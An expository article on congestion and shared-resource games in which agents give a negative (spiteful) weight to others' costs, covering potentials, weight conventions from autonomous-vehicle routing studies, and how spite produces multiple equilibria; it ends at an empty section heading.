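# Negatively weighted social preferences and multiple equilibria in shared-resource games

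## Shared-resource games and what a negative weight means

Congestion games are game-theoretic models in which several agents choose among shared resources, and each resource gets worse for its users as more agents use it. Roads are the usual example, but communication links, fishing grounds and markets with several sellers also fit. The standard theory assumes that each agent cares only about its own cost. A smaller literature gives each agent a weight $r$ on the other agents' costs. An agent with a positive $r$ is altruistic, while one with a negative $r$ is usually called spiteful, because it gains when others lose and will accept some cost of its own to make them lose.

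Most of the vocabulary comes from research on road traffic and computer networks, where the baseline assumption is that users are indifferent to one another. *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) assumes users who are "purely selfish (but not malicious)", meaning that each takes the quickest route and ignores the delay this causes others. A selfish driver who joins a jam delays hundreds of people without wanting to, whereas a spiteful driver counts that delay as part of the benefit. The two may well act the same way on a given morning, so the difference must be in what each is minimising.

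### Loads, costs and equilibrium

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of a congestion game. The game has a finite set of resources and $N$ agents, and each agent chooses one bundle of resources from its own list. On a road map, a bundle is a route and the resources are its stretches of road. The load $x_e$ on resource $e$ is the number of agents whose chosen bundle contains it. Each of those agents incurs a cost $c_e(x_e)$, which never falls as the load rises, and an agent's total cost is the sum over its bundle. In the network version, which *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) sets out, the resources are the edges of a directed graph, and each agent picks a path from its own source to its own destination.

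The social cost is the sum of all agents' actual costs, $\sum_e x_e\,c_e(x_e)$, and does not include their preferences. If a driver enjoys other people's delays, the social cost includes the driver's own delay but not the enjoyment.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Doing better means lowering whatever the agent is minimising, so the same roads can have different equilibria for selfish and spiteful drivers. An equilibrium is pure if every agent picks a definite bundle and mixed if some agents randomise.

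A game with finitely many agents is called atomic. Heavy traffic is often easier to model as a nonatomic game, in which the drivers form a continuum and each is too small to affect the load alone. Traffic researchers call the equilibrium of such a game a Wardrop equilibrium. Between any origin and destination, all routes in use have the same cost, and no unused route has a lower cost.

### Two roads

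Suppose a continuum of drivers with total mass 1 must choose between two identical roads connecting two towns. On a road with load $x$, each driver's travel time is $c(x)=x$. If more than half the drivers are on one road, each of them would save time by switching. So the selfish equilibrium is an even split, in which every driver's travel time is $\tfrac12$.

The even split also minimizes the social cost. With a fraction $x$ of drivers on the first road, the social cost is $x^2+(1-x)^2$. Its minimum is $\tfrac12$, at $x=\tfrac12$, and it reaches 1 when everyone takes the same road.

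That agreement between selfishness and efficiency does not hold in general. One more driver on a road with load $x$ incurs a cost of $c(x)$ and also slows everyone already there, each by $c'(x)$, which adds $x\,c'(x)$ to the others' total cost. Selfish drivers ignore this second term, the external cost. Roughgarden and Tardos restate a result from the 1950s: as long as $x\,c(x)$ is convex, the optimal traffic pattern is the equilibrium that drivers would reach if each of them minimised $c(x)+x\,c'(x)$. When $c(x)=x$, both terms equal $x$, so counting the external cost doubles the cost of each road and changes no comparison between them. The same holds in any network whose roads all have costs proportional to load. Selfish behaviour is therefore efficient in the two-roads game, and any loss at a spiteful equilibrium comes from the spite.

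The price of anarchy measures waste of this kind. It is the social cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. For the two roads it is 1. If the first road becomes a wide highway that costs 1 at any load and the second stays as it was, selfish drivers all take the second road, since it never costs more than 1, and the social cost is 1. Sending half of them along the highway would lower it to $\tfrac34$. The price of anarchy is therefore $\tfrac43$, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no nonatomic game with linear costs has a higher one. With steeper costs it can be higher. If the second road costs $x^p$, the ratio grows without limit as $p$ increases.

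In finite games with linear costs, the upper bound on the price of anarchy is higher, at $\tfrac52$. Piliouras and colleagues show that the pure equilibria that produce this bound are unstable, because agents using natural learning rules fail to reach them from almost all other starting points. The price of anarchy is therefore a rather poor predictor of how agents will behave, although it does bound the worst case.

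### A harvest from a common stock

In the second example the agents choose how much to take. Two users draw on a common stock, say a fishery, in amounts $q_1$ and $q_2$. Each unit is worth $12-q_1-q_2$, because a heavier total harvest makes every unit less profitable. User $i$ therefore earns

$$q_i\,(12-q_1-q_2).$$

If user 2 takes $q_2$, user 1 does best by taking $(12-q_2)/2$. User 2 does best by taking $(12-q_1)/2$, and both conditions hold only when each user takes 4. At this selfish equilibrium, each unit is worth 4 and each user earns 16.

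They could both do better. Their combined earnings from a total harvest of $Q$ are $Q(12-Q)$, which peaks at $Q=6$. If each takes 3, each earns 18. But a selfish user whose partner takes 3 does best by taking 4.5, which earns the user 20.25 and reduces the partner's earnings to 13.5.

When user 1 harvests slightly more, every unit that user 2 harvests loses value, so user 2's profit falls at a rate of $q_2$. This is the external cost. At the selfish equilibrium, it is about 4 per extra unit, while user 1's own profit stays almost unchanged. A selfish user has no reason to care about user 2's loss, but a spiteful user benefits from it and gives up almost no profit to cause it.

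This game is a Cournot duopoly, the textbook model of two firms that choose how much to produce. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, shows that it is also a congestion game in which an agent can split its use among several options. Each user divides a fixed capacity between staying idle, which has zero cost, and harvesting, which has a cost per unit equal to minus the unit's value. That cost, $q_1+q_2-12$, rises with the load, as a congestion cost should. It is negative in the relevant range, which represents a positive payoff because a payoff is a cost with the sign reversed.

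Negative costs make the price of anarchy awkward to use, so for this game it is safer to compare total profits directly, which are 32 at the selfish equilibrium and 36 at the joint optimum. More generally, Piliouras and colleagues show that shifting payoffs can drive the price of anarchy to infinity without changing any agent's incentives, and therefore without changing its behaviour.

### Rosenthal's potential

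Why should a congestion game have a pure equilibrium at all? Plenty of games have none. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal found an argument that covers every finite congestion game with selfish agents, and much of the later theory of altruism and spite builds on it. It uses a potential function, a single function of everybody's choices that changes by exactly as much as the moving agent's payoff whenever one agent moves. Rosenthal's is

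$$P=-\sum_e\big(c_e(1)+c_e(2)+\dots+c_e(x_e)\big).$$

Suppose an agent leaves a road with load $a$ for another road with load $b$. Its cost changes from the first road's cost at load $a$ to the second road's cost at load $b+1$. In the potential $P$, the first road's sum loses its last term, the cost at load $a$, and the second road's sum gains the cost at load $b+1$. No other term changes, so $P$ changes by the same amount as the agent's cost. The same argument holds when the agent changes several roads at once.

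So every move that helps the mover raises $P$ by the amount the mover gains. Because there are only finitely many ways to assign agents to resources, $P$ cannot rise forever, and any sequence of selfish improvements must stop. It stops at an equilibrium, where no agent can improve alone.

Suppose ten drivers choose between the two roads, and each driver's cost is the number of drivers on their road. With seven on one road and three on the other, $P=-(28+6)=-34$. If a driver moves from the fuller road to the other, their cost falls from 7 to 4, and $P$ rises by the same amount, 3, to $-31$. If a second driver does the same, their cost falls from 6 to 5, and $P$ rises by 1, to $-30$. Each road now has five drivers, and no one gains by moving because their cost would rise from 5 to 6.

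The potential $P$ differs from the negative of the social cost. At the even split, the social cost is 50 because each of the five users on each road has a cost of 5, whereas $P$ is computed from the sum $1+2+3+4+5$ for each road. Selfish agents increase $P$ when they reduce their own costs, but the maximum of $P$ need not minimize social cost, although it does in this two-road example.

For a continuum of drivers, an integral replaces the inner sum, and each road contributes $-\int_0^{x_e}c_e(t)\,dt$ to the potential. If costs strictly increase with load, the potential is strictly concave and its single peak is the selfish equilibrium. The harvest game also has a potential, $12(q_1+q_2)-q_1^2-q_2^2-q_1q_2$, with a single peak at $q_1=q_2=4$.

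### What the weight does

With a weight $r$, an agent no longer minimises its own cost. It minimises its perceived cost:

$$\text{perceived cost}_i=\text{cost}_i+r\sum_{j\neq i}\text{cost}_j.$$

Milchtaich uses this form with the same $r$ for every agent, as if they shared a social norm. An agent is selfish when $r=0$ and minimises the social cost when $r=1$. When $r$ is negative, any increase in another agent's cost lowers the agent's own perceived cost.

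Chen and Kempe's *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008) puts the weight on the external cost, which is the extra delay that a driver causes for others. In a finite game the two versions lead to the same choices, because the others' total cost is what it would have been without agent $i$, which $i$ cannot change, plus the external cost of $i$'s choice. For a continuum of drivers, only the external-cost version makes sense, because a single driver has no visible effect on anyone's total. The perceived cost of a road is then $c(x)+r\,x\,c'(x)$.

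A made-up choice among three routes separates the motives. The figures are in minutes, and the spiteful driver has $r=-0.5$.

| Route | Driver's own cost | Cost imposed on others | Perceived cost at $r=0$ | Perceived cost at $r=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| C | 30 | 8 | 30 | 26 |

The selfish driver takes A. The spiteful driver takes B, accepting two extra minutes to delay the others by six. Route C would delay the others slightly more, but twenty minutes is too long for the spiteful driver to accept. C is the best choice only when $r$ is below $-9$. A driver who ignores their own time and cares only about delaying the others also takes C.

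That last driver is malicious in the sense of *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008), where a malicious player controls part of the traffic and routes it to maximise the delay of the remaining, selfish drivers, ignoring its own delay. Malice is the limit of spite as $r$ goes to minus infinity, because dividing the perceived cost by the size of $r$ changes no choice but shrinks the agent's own cost towards zero while the others' costs stay. Milchtaich instead reserves "malice" for a few exceptional users and uses "spite" for a bad norm that everybody shares. The two distinctions usually go together in the models, but they are separate, since a whole population could be malicious in the first sense and a single driver could be mildly spiteful.

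Because $r$ applies to each other agent's cost separately, even a small negative weight can have a large effect when there are many agents. Suppose a driver with $r=-0.1$ shares a road with 100 others. A manoeuvre that adds one second to each of their trips adds 100 seconds in all, and the driver would accept a delay of almost ten seconds to do it.

### Equilibria that differ only in who does what

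Finite games usually have several equilibria even when the agents are selfish, so in most of them spite does not turn a single equilibrium into several.

Put two selfish drivers on the two roads. Either Ann takes the first road and Bob the second, or the other way round. Both arrangements are equilibria, and the roads look the same in each. With ten drivers there are 252 pure equilibria, one for each way of choosing the five who take the first road, and every one of them has five drivers on each road and a social cost of 50. Milchtaich calls such outcomes equivalent: the loads agree, and only the roles differ. (The two drivers also have a mixed equilibrium, in which each tosses a coin. They sometimes collide, so the expected cost is 1.5 each, where a fixed assignment would give them 1.)

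Selfish equilibria sometimes differ in their loads, and then they can also differ in social cost. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two drivers make a trip with two legs. Each leg has two roads, one with a cost of $t^2$ to each of its $t$ users and one with a cost of $3t$. A bypass covers the whole trip at a cost of $5t$. In one equilibrium, each driver takes the $t^2$ road on a different leg and the $3t$ road on the other, for a cost of 4 each. Neither can improve by moving alone, since sharing the other driver's $t^2$ road would raise the cost to 5, and the bypass also has a cost of 5. In another equilibrium, one driver takes both $t^2$ roads, for a cost of 2, and the other takes the bypass, for a cost of 5. The total cost is 8 in the first equilibrium and 7 in the second, but both drivers would have to move to get from the first to the second.

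In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik (2018) asked how many altruists it takes to make an optimal outcome stable. Because a finite game may have several equilibria, they had to split the question in two. They looked for the smallest number of altruists that makes at least one equilibrium optimal, and the smallest number that makes every equilibrium optimal. In some games, no number of altruists is large enough to make every equilibrium optimal.

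Anyone claiming that spite multiplies equilibria therefore has to specify whether the loads change or only the roles. In the continuum version of the two-roads game, the selfish equilibrium puts half the population on each road, but any half can take the first road. A strong enough negative weight can support an equilibrium with uneven loads, which selfishness alone cannot. In the harvest game, the selfish equilibrium fixes each user's share as well as the total.

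## How a negative weight is written into an agent's objective

Researchers write spite into an agent's objective in several ways, so a weight of $-1$ can mean anything from almost no spite to pure malice, depending on what it multiplies. Nearly all the formulas below can be rewritten using a single weight $r$ on each other agent's cost, with the agent's own cost weighted 1. Multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change the agent's choices, so only the ratio between the weights matters.

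### Others' cost and total cost

Milchtaich defines the objective as a mixture of the agent's own payoff and a social payoff. In terms of costs, with a total that includes the agent's own cost, the mixture is

$$(1-r)\,\text{own}+r\,\text{total}=\text{own}+r\,\text{others}.$$

The two sides are equal because the total includes the agent's own cost, so weighting the total by $r$ adds back the $r$ subtracted in the first term. Hoefer and Skopalik also use the left-hand side. They keep the weight between 0 and 1 because they study altruists, but the same algebra holds for negative weights. For the spiteful driver on route B, who spends 12 minutes and costs the others 6, the left-hand side gives $1.5\times12-0.5\times18=9$, the same perceived cost as before.

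An objective may put a weight $a$ on the agent's own cost and $b$ on a second term. If the second term is the others' cost, then $r=b/a$. If it is the total cost, then $r=b/(a+b)$. Weights of 2 and $-1$ therefore give $r=-0.5$ with the others' cost and $r=-1$ with the total. If $b$ is negative and the denominator is zero, the agent's own cost drops out of the objective and the agent is malicious. If $b$ and the denominator are both negative, the agent wants to raise its own cost too.

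### The marginal effect of one agent

Milchtaich derives the perceived cost for a continuum of drivers from the same mixture, with the marginal social cost, $c(x)+x\,c'(x)$, in place of the total. This is the rate at which the total rises with traffic on the road, so it includes the additional driver's own cost:

$$(1-r)\,c(x)+r\,\big(c(x)+x\,c'(x)\big)=c(x)+r\,x\,c'(x).$$

Hoefer and Skopalik give the counterpart for a finite game. When an $n$th user joins a resource, the total cost there rises by $n\,c(n)-(n-1)\,c(n-1)$, and a pure altruist behaves like a selfish agent who has to pay that amount. It splits into the newcomer's own cost, $c(n)$, and the increase for the $n-1$ users already there. An agent with weight $r$ therefore has a perceived cost of

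$$c(n)+r\,(n-1)\,\big(c(n)-c(n-1)\big).$$

On a road whose cost equals its load, a driver's weighted cost is $n+r(n-1)$ in a finite game with $n$ users and $(1+r)x$ in the continuum with load $x$. With ten users and $r=-0.5$, the values are 5.5 and 5. They differ because a driver in a finite game does not delay itself, but the difference matters little on a busy road. At $r=-1$, the values are 1 and 0 at any load, so the driver no longer minds how crowded the road is.

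### Rerunning the day without the agent

A realistic traffic simulator has no simple cost function to differentiate, because it moves individual vehicles through junctions and queues. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, measure the external cost directly. After each simulated day they run the day again with one autonomous vehicle removed and every other vehicle's route and departure time unchanged. They then add up how much longer the other vehicles took when the missing one was present. If $e_i$ is the vehicle's own travel time and $m_i$ is this sum, its reward is

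$$-e_i-\beta\,m_i.$$

The vehicle maximises the reward, so it minimises $e_i+\beta m_i$ with $\beta=r$. Its route does not affect the travel times in the rerun, so subtracting them does not change its choices. In an ordinary congestion game, $m_i$ equals the term $(n-1)\big(c(n)-c(n-1)\big)$ from the finite formula, summed over the agent's resources.

Psarou and colleagues wanted considerate vehicles, so they tried values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A negative $\beta$ would make the same vehicles spiteful. The method requires a lot of computation, with some 4.14 million extra simulations for about 414 autonomous vehicles over 10,000 days of training. It also leaves out any later harm or relief that results when other drivers change their routes in response.

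### Angles, and a conversion that goes wrong easily

Social value orientation (SVO), which psychologists developed to measure people's preferences, expresses the weight as an angle $\theta$. The usual objective is $\cos\theta$ times the agent's own outcome plus $\sin\theta$ times the other's. Dividing this objective by $\cos\theta$ gives the other's outcome a weight of $r=\tan\theta$, so an angle of $-45°$ corresponds to $r=-1$.

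Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, use the angle differently. They model a weaving ramp, a stretch of motorway where an entrance and an exit lie so close together that joining and leaving vehicles cross each other's paths. Through traffic in the lane next to the ramps can stay there or move over. If $J$ is the delay from one of these choices, $x$ the share of drivers making it and $J_{\text{soc}}$ the social cost, a driver with angle $\theta$ minimises

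$$\cos\theta\;J+\sin\theta\;\frac{\partial J_{\text{soc}}}{\partial x}.$$

The derivative is the marginal social cost, so it already contains the driver's own delay. Write it as $J+E$, where $E$ is the external cost. The objective is then $(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)\,J+\sin\theta\,E$, and dividing by the first bracket gives

$$r=\frac{\sin\theta}{\cos\theta+\sin\theta}=\frac{\tan\theta}{1+\tan\theta}.$$

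| Angle | $r$ if the second term is the others' cost | $r$ if it is marginal social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | own cost drops out (pure concern for others) | 1 |
| 45° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| −18.4° | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| −26.6° | −0.5 | −1 |
| −45° | −1 | own cost drops out (malice) |

In Wang and colleagues' ramp model, the weight on a driver's own delay is negative below $-45°$, so a driver at $-60°$ would prefer to be late, other things being equal. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the whole range from $-90°$ to $0°$ competitive, and speak of "sadomasochism" only beyond $-90°$. A reader who applies the usual rule to this model would mistake a malicious driver at $-45°$ for one who values a minute of someone else's delay as much as a minute of their own time.

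They also give two different limits on how spiteful a driver may be. The caption to their diagram of the angles gives the condition $\cos\theta+\sin\theta>0$, which keeps some positive weight on the driver's own delay. Their theorem about mixed traffic requires the stricter condition $\cos\theta+2\sin\theta>0$. Delay in the model rises linearly with load at some rate $K$, so the perceived cost rises at the rate $(\cos\theta+2\sin\theta)K$. For negative angles, this rate is positive only above $-26.6°$, or $r>-1$. The theorem therefore covers only spite mild enough that a driver's perceived cost still rises as a lane gets more crowded.

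The conversion also matters for altruists. In one numerical example, Wang and colleagues use four types of autonomous vehicle, with angles of 36°, 45°, 60° and 90° and weights of 0.42, 0.5, 0.63 and 1. Under the usual rule, the third type would value others' time at 1.73 times its own, and the fourth would ignore its own time.

### Separate weights for the fleet and for human drivers

So far the agent has put the same weight on everybody else. A company running a fleet of vehicles may want to help its own vehicles and harm the rest, which requires at least two weights.

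Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, give the decision to a single operator, who chooses each day how many connected autonomous vehicles to send down each of two routes. The operator minimises

$$\lambda_F\,T_F+\lambda_H\,T_H,$$

where $T_F$ is the summed travel time of the fleet and $T_H$ that of the human drivers. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, instead let each vehicle learn for itself. A vehicle's objective has four terms, namely its own travel time and the average times of its own group, of the other group and of all traffic:

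$$\varphi_1T_{\text{own}}+\varphi_2T_{\text{group}}+\varphi_3T_{\text{other}}+\varphi_4T_{\text{all}}.$$

This formula produces six types of vehicle. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) offers the same six in a simulator for testing how autonomous vehicles choose routes among human drivers. The table converts both sets of weights. $F$ is the number of fleet vehicles in the averages, $H$ is the number of human drivers and $N$ is the total number of vehicles.

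| Type | Operator's weights (fleet, humans) | Resulting $r$ (fleet, humans) | Vehicle's weights (own, group, other, all) | Resulting $r$ (fleet, humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Collaborative | – | – | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1/(F+1), 0 |
| Social | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1/(N+1), 1/(N+1) |
| Altruistic | 0, 1 | only humans count | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
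| Competitive | – | – | 2, 0, −1, 0 | 0, −1/(2H) |
| Disruptive | 1, −9 | 1, −9 | – | – |
| Malicious | 0, −1 | only humans count, negatively | 0, 0, −1, 0 | only humans count, negatively |

"Selfish" and "altruistic" mean different things for an operator and for a vehicle in the learning model. A selfish operator adds up the travel times of all its vehicles, so each one acts as if it gave the others' times the same weight as its own, whereas a selfish vehicle gives weight only to its own time. An altruistic operator would accept any delay to its own passengers to save the human drivers a minute. An altruistic vehicle only minimises the average time over all traffic, an objective Jamróz and colleagues call social.

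Only the malicious type means much the same in both models. Its objective rewards delaying only the human drivers and gives no weight to the fleet.

The disruptive and competitive types are the spiteful ones in the narrower sense, since they value their own time and also want the human drivers to lose. Jamróz and colleagues describe the disruptive strategy as harming human drivers "at a bounded own cost", but the formula sets a rate of exchange rather than a bound. The operator accepts another minute of fleet travel time whenever this adds more than about seven seconds to the human drivers' total.

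The competitive vehicle's weights are 2 and $-1$, with the $-1$ applied to an average over the human drivers. With 60 human drivers, $r$ is $-1/120$, so the vehicle accepts one second of delay only if this delays the human drivers by more than 120 seconds in total. By that measure, the disruptive operator's spite is about a thousand times as strong. In heavy traffic a competitive vehicle is close to a selfish one, and it gets closer as the number of human drivers in the average grows.

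### Signs, scale and caps

The signs in some of these formulas are also easy to misread. Akman and colleagues call their four-term sum a reward, but it grows with travel time, and they have the vehicles minimise it. COeXISTENCE, the research project behind the simulator, defines a human driver's reward in its online documentation as minus the travel time, but gives the vehicles' formula without the minus sign. A learning algorithm that maximised this formula as written would train the malicious vehicles to shorten human trips.

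The same mistake can produce spite by accident. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) set a vehicle's reward to the negative of its own travel time plus $\beta$ times its effect on others. Their equation defines that effect as the others' travel times with the vehicle minus their times without it, so a programmer who followed it with a positive $\beta$ would reward vehicles for delaying others. The algorithm they print subtracts in the opposite order and so penalises delay, as the aim of the work requires.

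Even with the sign settled, that $\beta$ does not convert to a single $r$. Psarou and colleagues apply the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, to each affected driver's change in travel time before adding up the effects, to keep extreme values from dominating. Tanh is close to the identity for small numbers and levels off at 1 and $-1$. In their sample from a small test network, delays of 21, 9.6 and 1.2 seconds that one vehicle causes another count as 1.00, 1.00 and 0.83 after the tanh.

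Most of their experiments use $\beta=200$, so a vehicle will give up at most 200 seconds of its own time to spare one driver a delay, however long the delay is. The weight per second of harm is about 139 for the shortest of the three delays and 9.5 for the longest. Psarou and colleagues use 0.1 in their 2026 work, but without a tanh, so the ratio between the two values does not mean that a vehicle with $\beta=200$ is two thousand times as considerate.

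With a negative $\beta$, the cap would also change whom the vehicle harms. Delaying ten drivers by two seconds each would count as 9.6, while delaying one driver by twenty seconds would count as 1, although the total delay is the same. The vehicle would therefore favor small delays to many drivers and gain almost nothing by delaying one driver for more than a few seconds.

If an objective is a plain weighted sum, switching every travel time from seconds to minutes leaves $r$ unchanged. With a tanh, the switch changes $r$, because 21 seconds becomes 0.35 minutes, which the tanh maps to 0.34, far below the cap. The travel times from the rerun also no longer cancel. Whether another ten seconds of delay to a driver noticeably changes the objective now depends on how much the vehicle has already delayed that driver.

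## How negative weights turn one equilibrium into several

Selfish drivers spread out because crowded roads are slow. Spite weakens this tendency and can reverse it. A fuller road is slower but has more people to delay, so a sufficiently spiteful driver will prefer it. Traffic can then pile up on any of several roads, and each pile-up can be an equilibrium.

Spite can also produce several equilibria without making crowded resources attractive. If traffic on one route obstructs another, a few spiteful agents may take a bad route just to delay the rest. Each way of choosing which agents do this then gives a separate equilibrium.

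### When crowding becomes attractive

Suppose first that the drivers form a continuum and all have the same weight $r$, so that the perceived cost of a road is $c(x)+r\,x\,c'(x)$. Many cost curves have the form $c(x)=a x^k+b$, where $b$ is the cost of the empty road and $a$ and $k$ are positive. The external cost is then $k\,a x^k$, and the perceived cost is

$$a(1+rk)\,x^k+b.$$

The perceived cost rises with the load only if $r>-1/k$. Congestion delays a driver by $ax^k$, and the driver delays others by a total of $k$ times as much. If $r=-1/k$, the driver's satisfaction at delaying others exactly offsets their own delay, so the perceived cost is $b$ however full the road is. If the driver is more spiteful than that, the perceived cost falls as the road fills up.

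For linear costs the threshold is $-1$, which is also the limit in Wang and colleagues' theorem about the weaving ramp. Steeper curves have thresholds closer to zero. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) uses the standard curve of the US Bureau of Public Roads, in which travel time is the free-flow time multiplied by $1+0.15\,(x/m)^4$, where $m$ is the road's capacity. Here $k=4$, so the threshold is $-\tfrac14$. If a road takes 10 minutes when empty, then at capacity each driver takes 11.5 minutes, including 1.5 of congestion delay, and adds 6 minutes to the others' total. A driver with a weight of $-\tfrac14$ counts those 6 minutes as a benefit of 1.5, which exactly cancels the driver's own delay.

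With other curves the threshold depends on the load. Azad, Altman and El-Azouzi (2008), in *From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games*, use a cost of $1/(C-x)$ for some of their links, which is the average delay in a simple queue with capacity $C$. Differentiating the perceived cost shows that it rises with load only if

$$r>-\frac{C-x}{C+x}.$$

This threshold is $-\tfrac13$ at half capacity and about $-0.05$ at 90 per cent of capacity. Near capacity, one more user delays the others so much that even slight spite makes crowding attractive.

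### Two roads at a weight of −2

In the two-roads game, each driver's travel time equals the load on their road, so the perceived cost is $(1+r)x$. At $r=-2$ this cost is $-x$, so each driver prefers the fuller road.

The even split is still an equilibrium, because both roads have a perceived cost of $-\tfrac12$ and nobody gains by switching. But if everyone is on the first road, its perceived cost is $-1$ and that of the empty road is 0. A driver who switched would have a trip that took no time, but would lose the pleasure of delaying everyone else, which at this weight is worth twice as much as the time saved. So everyone stays. The same is true if everyone is on the second road. No other split is an equilibrium, because $-x$ and $-(1-x)$ are equal only at $x=\tfrac12$.

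The game now has three equilibrium load patterns instead of one. In the two new ones, every driver's travel time doubles from $\tfrac12$ to 1. These three patterns are the equilibria at every weight below $-1$. At exactly $-1$, the perceived cost is zero on both roads, so every split is an equilibrium.

### Crossing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient

If every road's perceived cost rises strictly with its load, the equilibrium loads are unique. This is because the drivers behave like selfish drivers whose ordinary costs are the perceived costs, and selfish equilibrium loads are unique when costs strictly increase. Milchtaich states this result for weights from 0 to 1, but the argument also works for any negative weight that keeps every perceived cost rising. If roads have different exponents, the largest one determines how negative the weight can be for the argument to hold.

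The converse fails, because one road may be so much better than the other that no amount of company makes up for the difference. Let the travel times be $x+b_1$ on the first road and $(1-x)+b_2$ on the second, where $x$ is the share of drivers on the first. If everyone is on the second road, a driver compares $(1+r)+b_2$ with the empty first road's $b_1$ and stays only if

$$b_2-b_1\le-(1+r).$$

The condition for everyone to take the first road is the same with $b_1$ and $b_2$ swapped. The two outcomes in which everyone takes the same road are therefore both equilibria only when the gap between the fixed costs is at most $-(1+r)$. Otherwise there is just one equilibrium. With a gap of 0.5, for example, the weight $r$ must be $-1.5$ or lower for both to be equilibria.

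| Weight $r$ | Share on the first road, identical roads | Share on the first road, second road 0.5 slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | ¾ |
| −0.5 | ½ | 1 |
| −1 | any split | 1 |
| −1.25 | 0, ½ or 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0, ½ or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| −2 | 0, ½ or 1 | 0, ¼ or 1 |

In the right-hand column, moderate spite moves the drivers onto the faster road until all of them are there at $-0.5$. They stay there as the weight passes the threshold at $-1$, and a second equilibrium, with everyone on the slower road, appears only at $-1.5$. At $-2$ there is also an equilibrium in between. Oddly, it puts three quarters of the drivers on the road with the higher fixed cost, because the slower road is as attractive as the faster one only when it has more drivers.

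The gap matters just as much with the traffic engineers' curve, whose fixed costs are large compared with its congestion delays. Suppose that one road takes 10 minutes when empty, the other takes 11, and each has just enough capacity for all the traffic. Selfish drivers put about 90 per cent of the traffic on the first road. Perceived costs stop rising with traffic at a weight of $-0.25$, but the extra minute on the second road means that everyone taking it becomes an equilibrium only at about $-0.40$, a shift of more than half the original critical weight.

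In some networks, no negative weight, however strong, creates a second equilibrium. One example is the pair of roads used earlier to illustrate the price of anarchy, a highway with a cost of 1 at any load and a second road with a cost equal to its load. At any negative weight, all drivers take the second road in equilibrium, because its perceived cost is $1+r$, less than the highway's 1. They would all stay on the highway only if their presence there slowed others, but the highway's cost is fixed at 1 and the empty second road costs nothing.

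### A finite number of drivers

With finitely many drivers, each of them notices the effect of their own move, and this removes the even split from the list. If a road's cost at load $x$ is $ax+b$, a user's perceived cost, from the finite formula for the external cost, is

$$a\,[\,1+(1+r)(x-1)\,]+b.$$

A user alone on the road has a perceived cost of $a+b$ at any weight, because there is nobody else to delay. Each further user adds $a(1+r)$ to this cost, so the threshold for linear costs is $-1$, as in the continuum.

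Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, each driver's cost is the number of users on their road, and each driver gives the others' total cost a weight of $r=-2$. The perceived cost at load $x$ is then $2-x$. With five drivers on each road, it is $-3$. A driver who switches raises the other road's load to six and lowers their own perceived cost to $-4$. The driver's actual cost rises from 5 to 6, but the other nine drivers' total rises from 45 to 46, which counts as a gain of 2 for the driver at this weight. Drivers keep switching to the fuller road until all ten are on it. They then stay because their perceived cost is $-8$, and moving to the empty road would raise it to 1.

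So the only pure equilibria are the two in which all the drivers take the same road. The selfish game has 252 pure equilibria, all with the same loads, so spite reduces the number of equilibria but raises the number of load patterns from one to two. At exactly $r=-1$, all 1,024 ways of assigning the drivers to the roads are equilibria.

### The shape of the potential

Rosenthal's potential gives a more general view. Let $P$ be the potential of the selfish game and $f$ the total payoff, which is the social cost with its sign reversed. Milchtaich shows that the game with weight $r$ has the potential

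$$P_r=(1-r)\,P+r f.$$

An agent with weight $r$ maximises $(1-r)$ times its own payoff plus $r$ times the total payoff. When it moves, its own payoff changes by the same amount as $P$, so its objective changes by the same amount as $P_r$.

In the continuum, a peak of the potential is always an equilibrium. If the potential is concave, so that it never curves upwards, the reverse also holds and every equilibrium is a highest point. A strictly concave potential has only one. Whether $P_r$ is concave depends on how the two parts combine. When costs rise and $r$ is negative, $(1-r)P$ is concave and more strongly curved than before, but $f$ is usually concave too, and multiplying it by a negative number turns it upside down. For a road with cost $ax^k+b$, the congestion parts of $P$ and $f$ are $-\tfrac{a}{k+1}x^{k+1}$ and $-a x^{k+1}$. Added with their weights, they give

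$$-\frac{a(1+rk)}{k+1}\,x^{k+1},$$

which stops being concave at $r=-1/k$, the same threshold as before.

For the two identical roads, the whole potential is

$$P_r=-\frac{1+r}{2}\,\big(x^2+(1-x)^2\big).$$

At $r=0$ this is a hill, with height $-\tfrac14$ in the middle and $-\tfrac12$ at the ends. At $r=-1$ it is flat. At $r=-2$ it is a valley, with height $\tfrac14$ in the middle and $\tfrac12$ at the ends, which are now the peaks. The bottom of the valley is an equilibrium only because a single driver in a continuum is too small to move the traffic away from it. Whether a population would stay there depends on the equilibrium's stability.

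When the roads are unequal, the potential can be convex and still have only one peak. For example, if the second road is 0.5 slower and $r=-1.25$, the potential is convex but rises all the way from $x=0$ to $x=1$, so its only peak is at $x=1$. A second peak appears at $x=0$ only when spite is stronger.

### Users who can split their traffic

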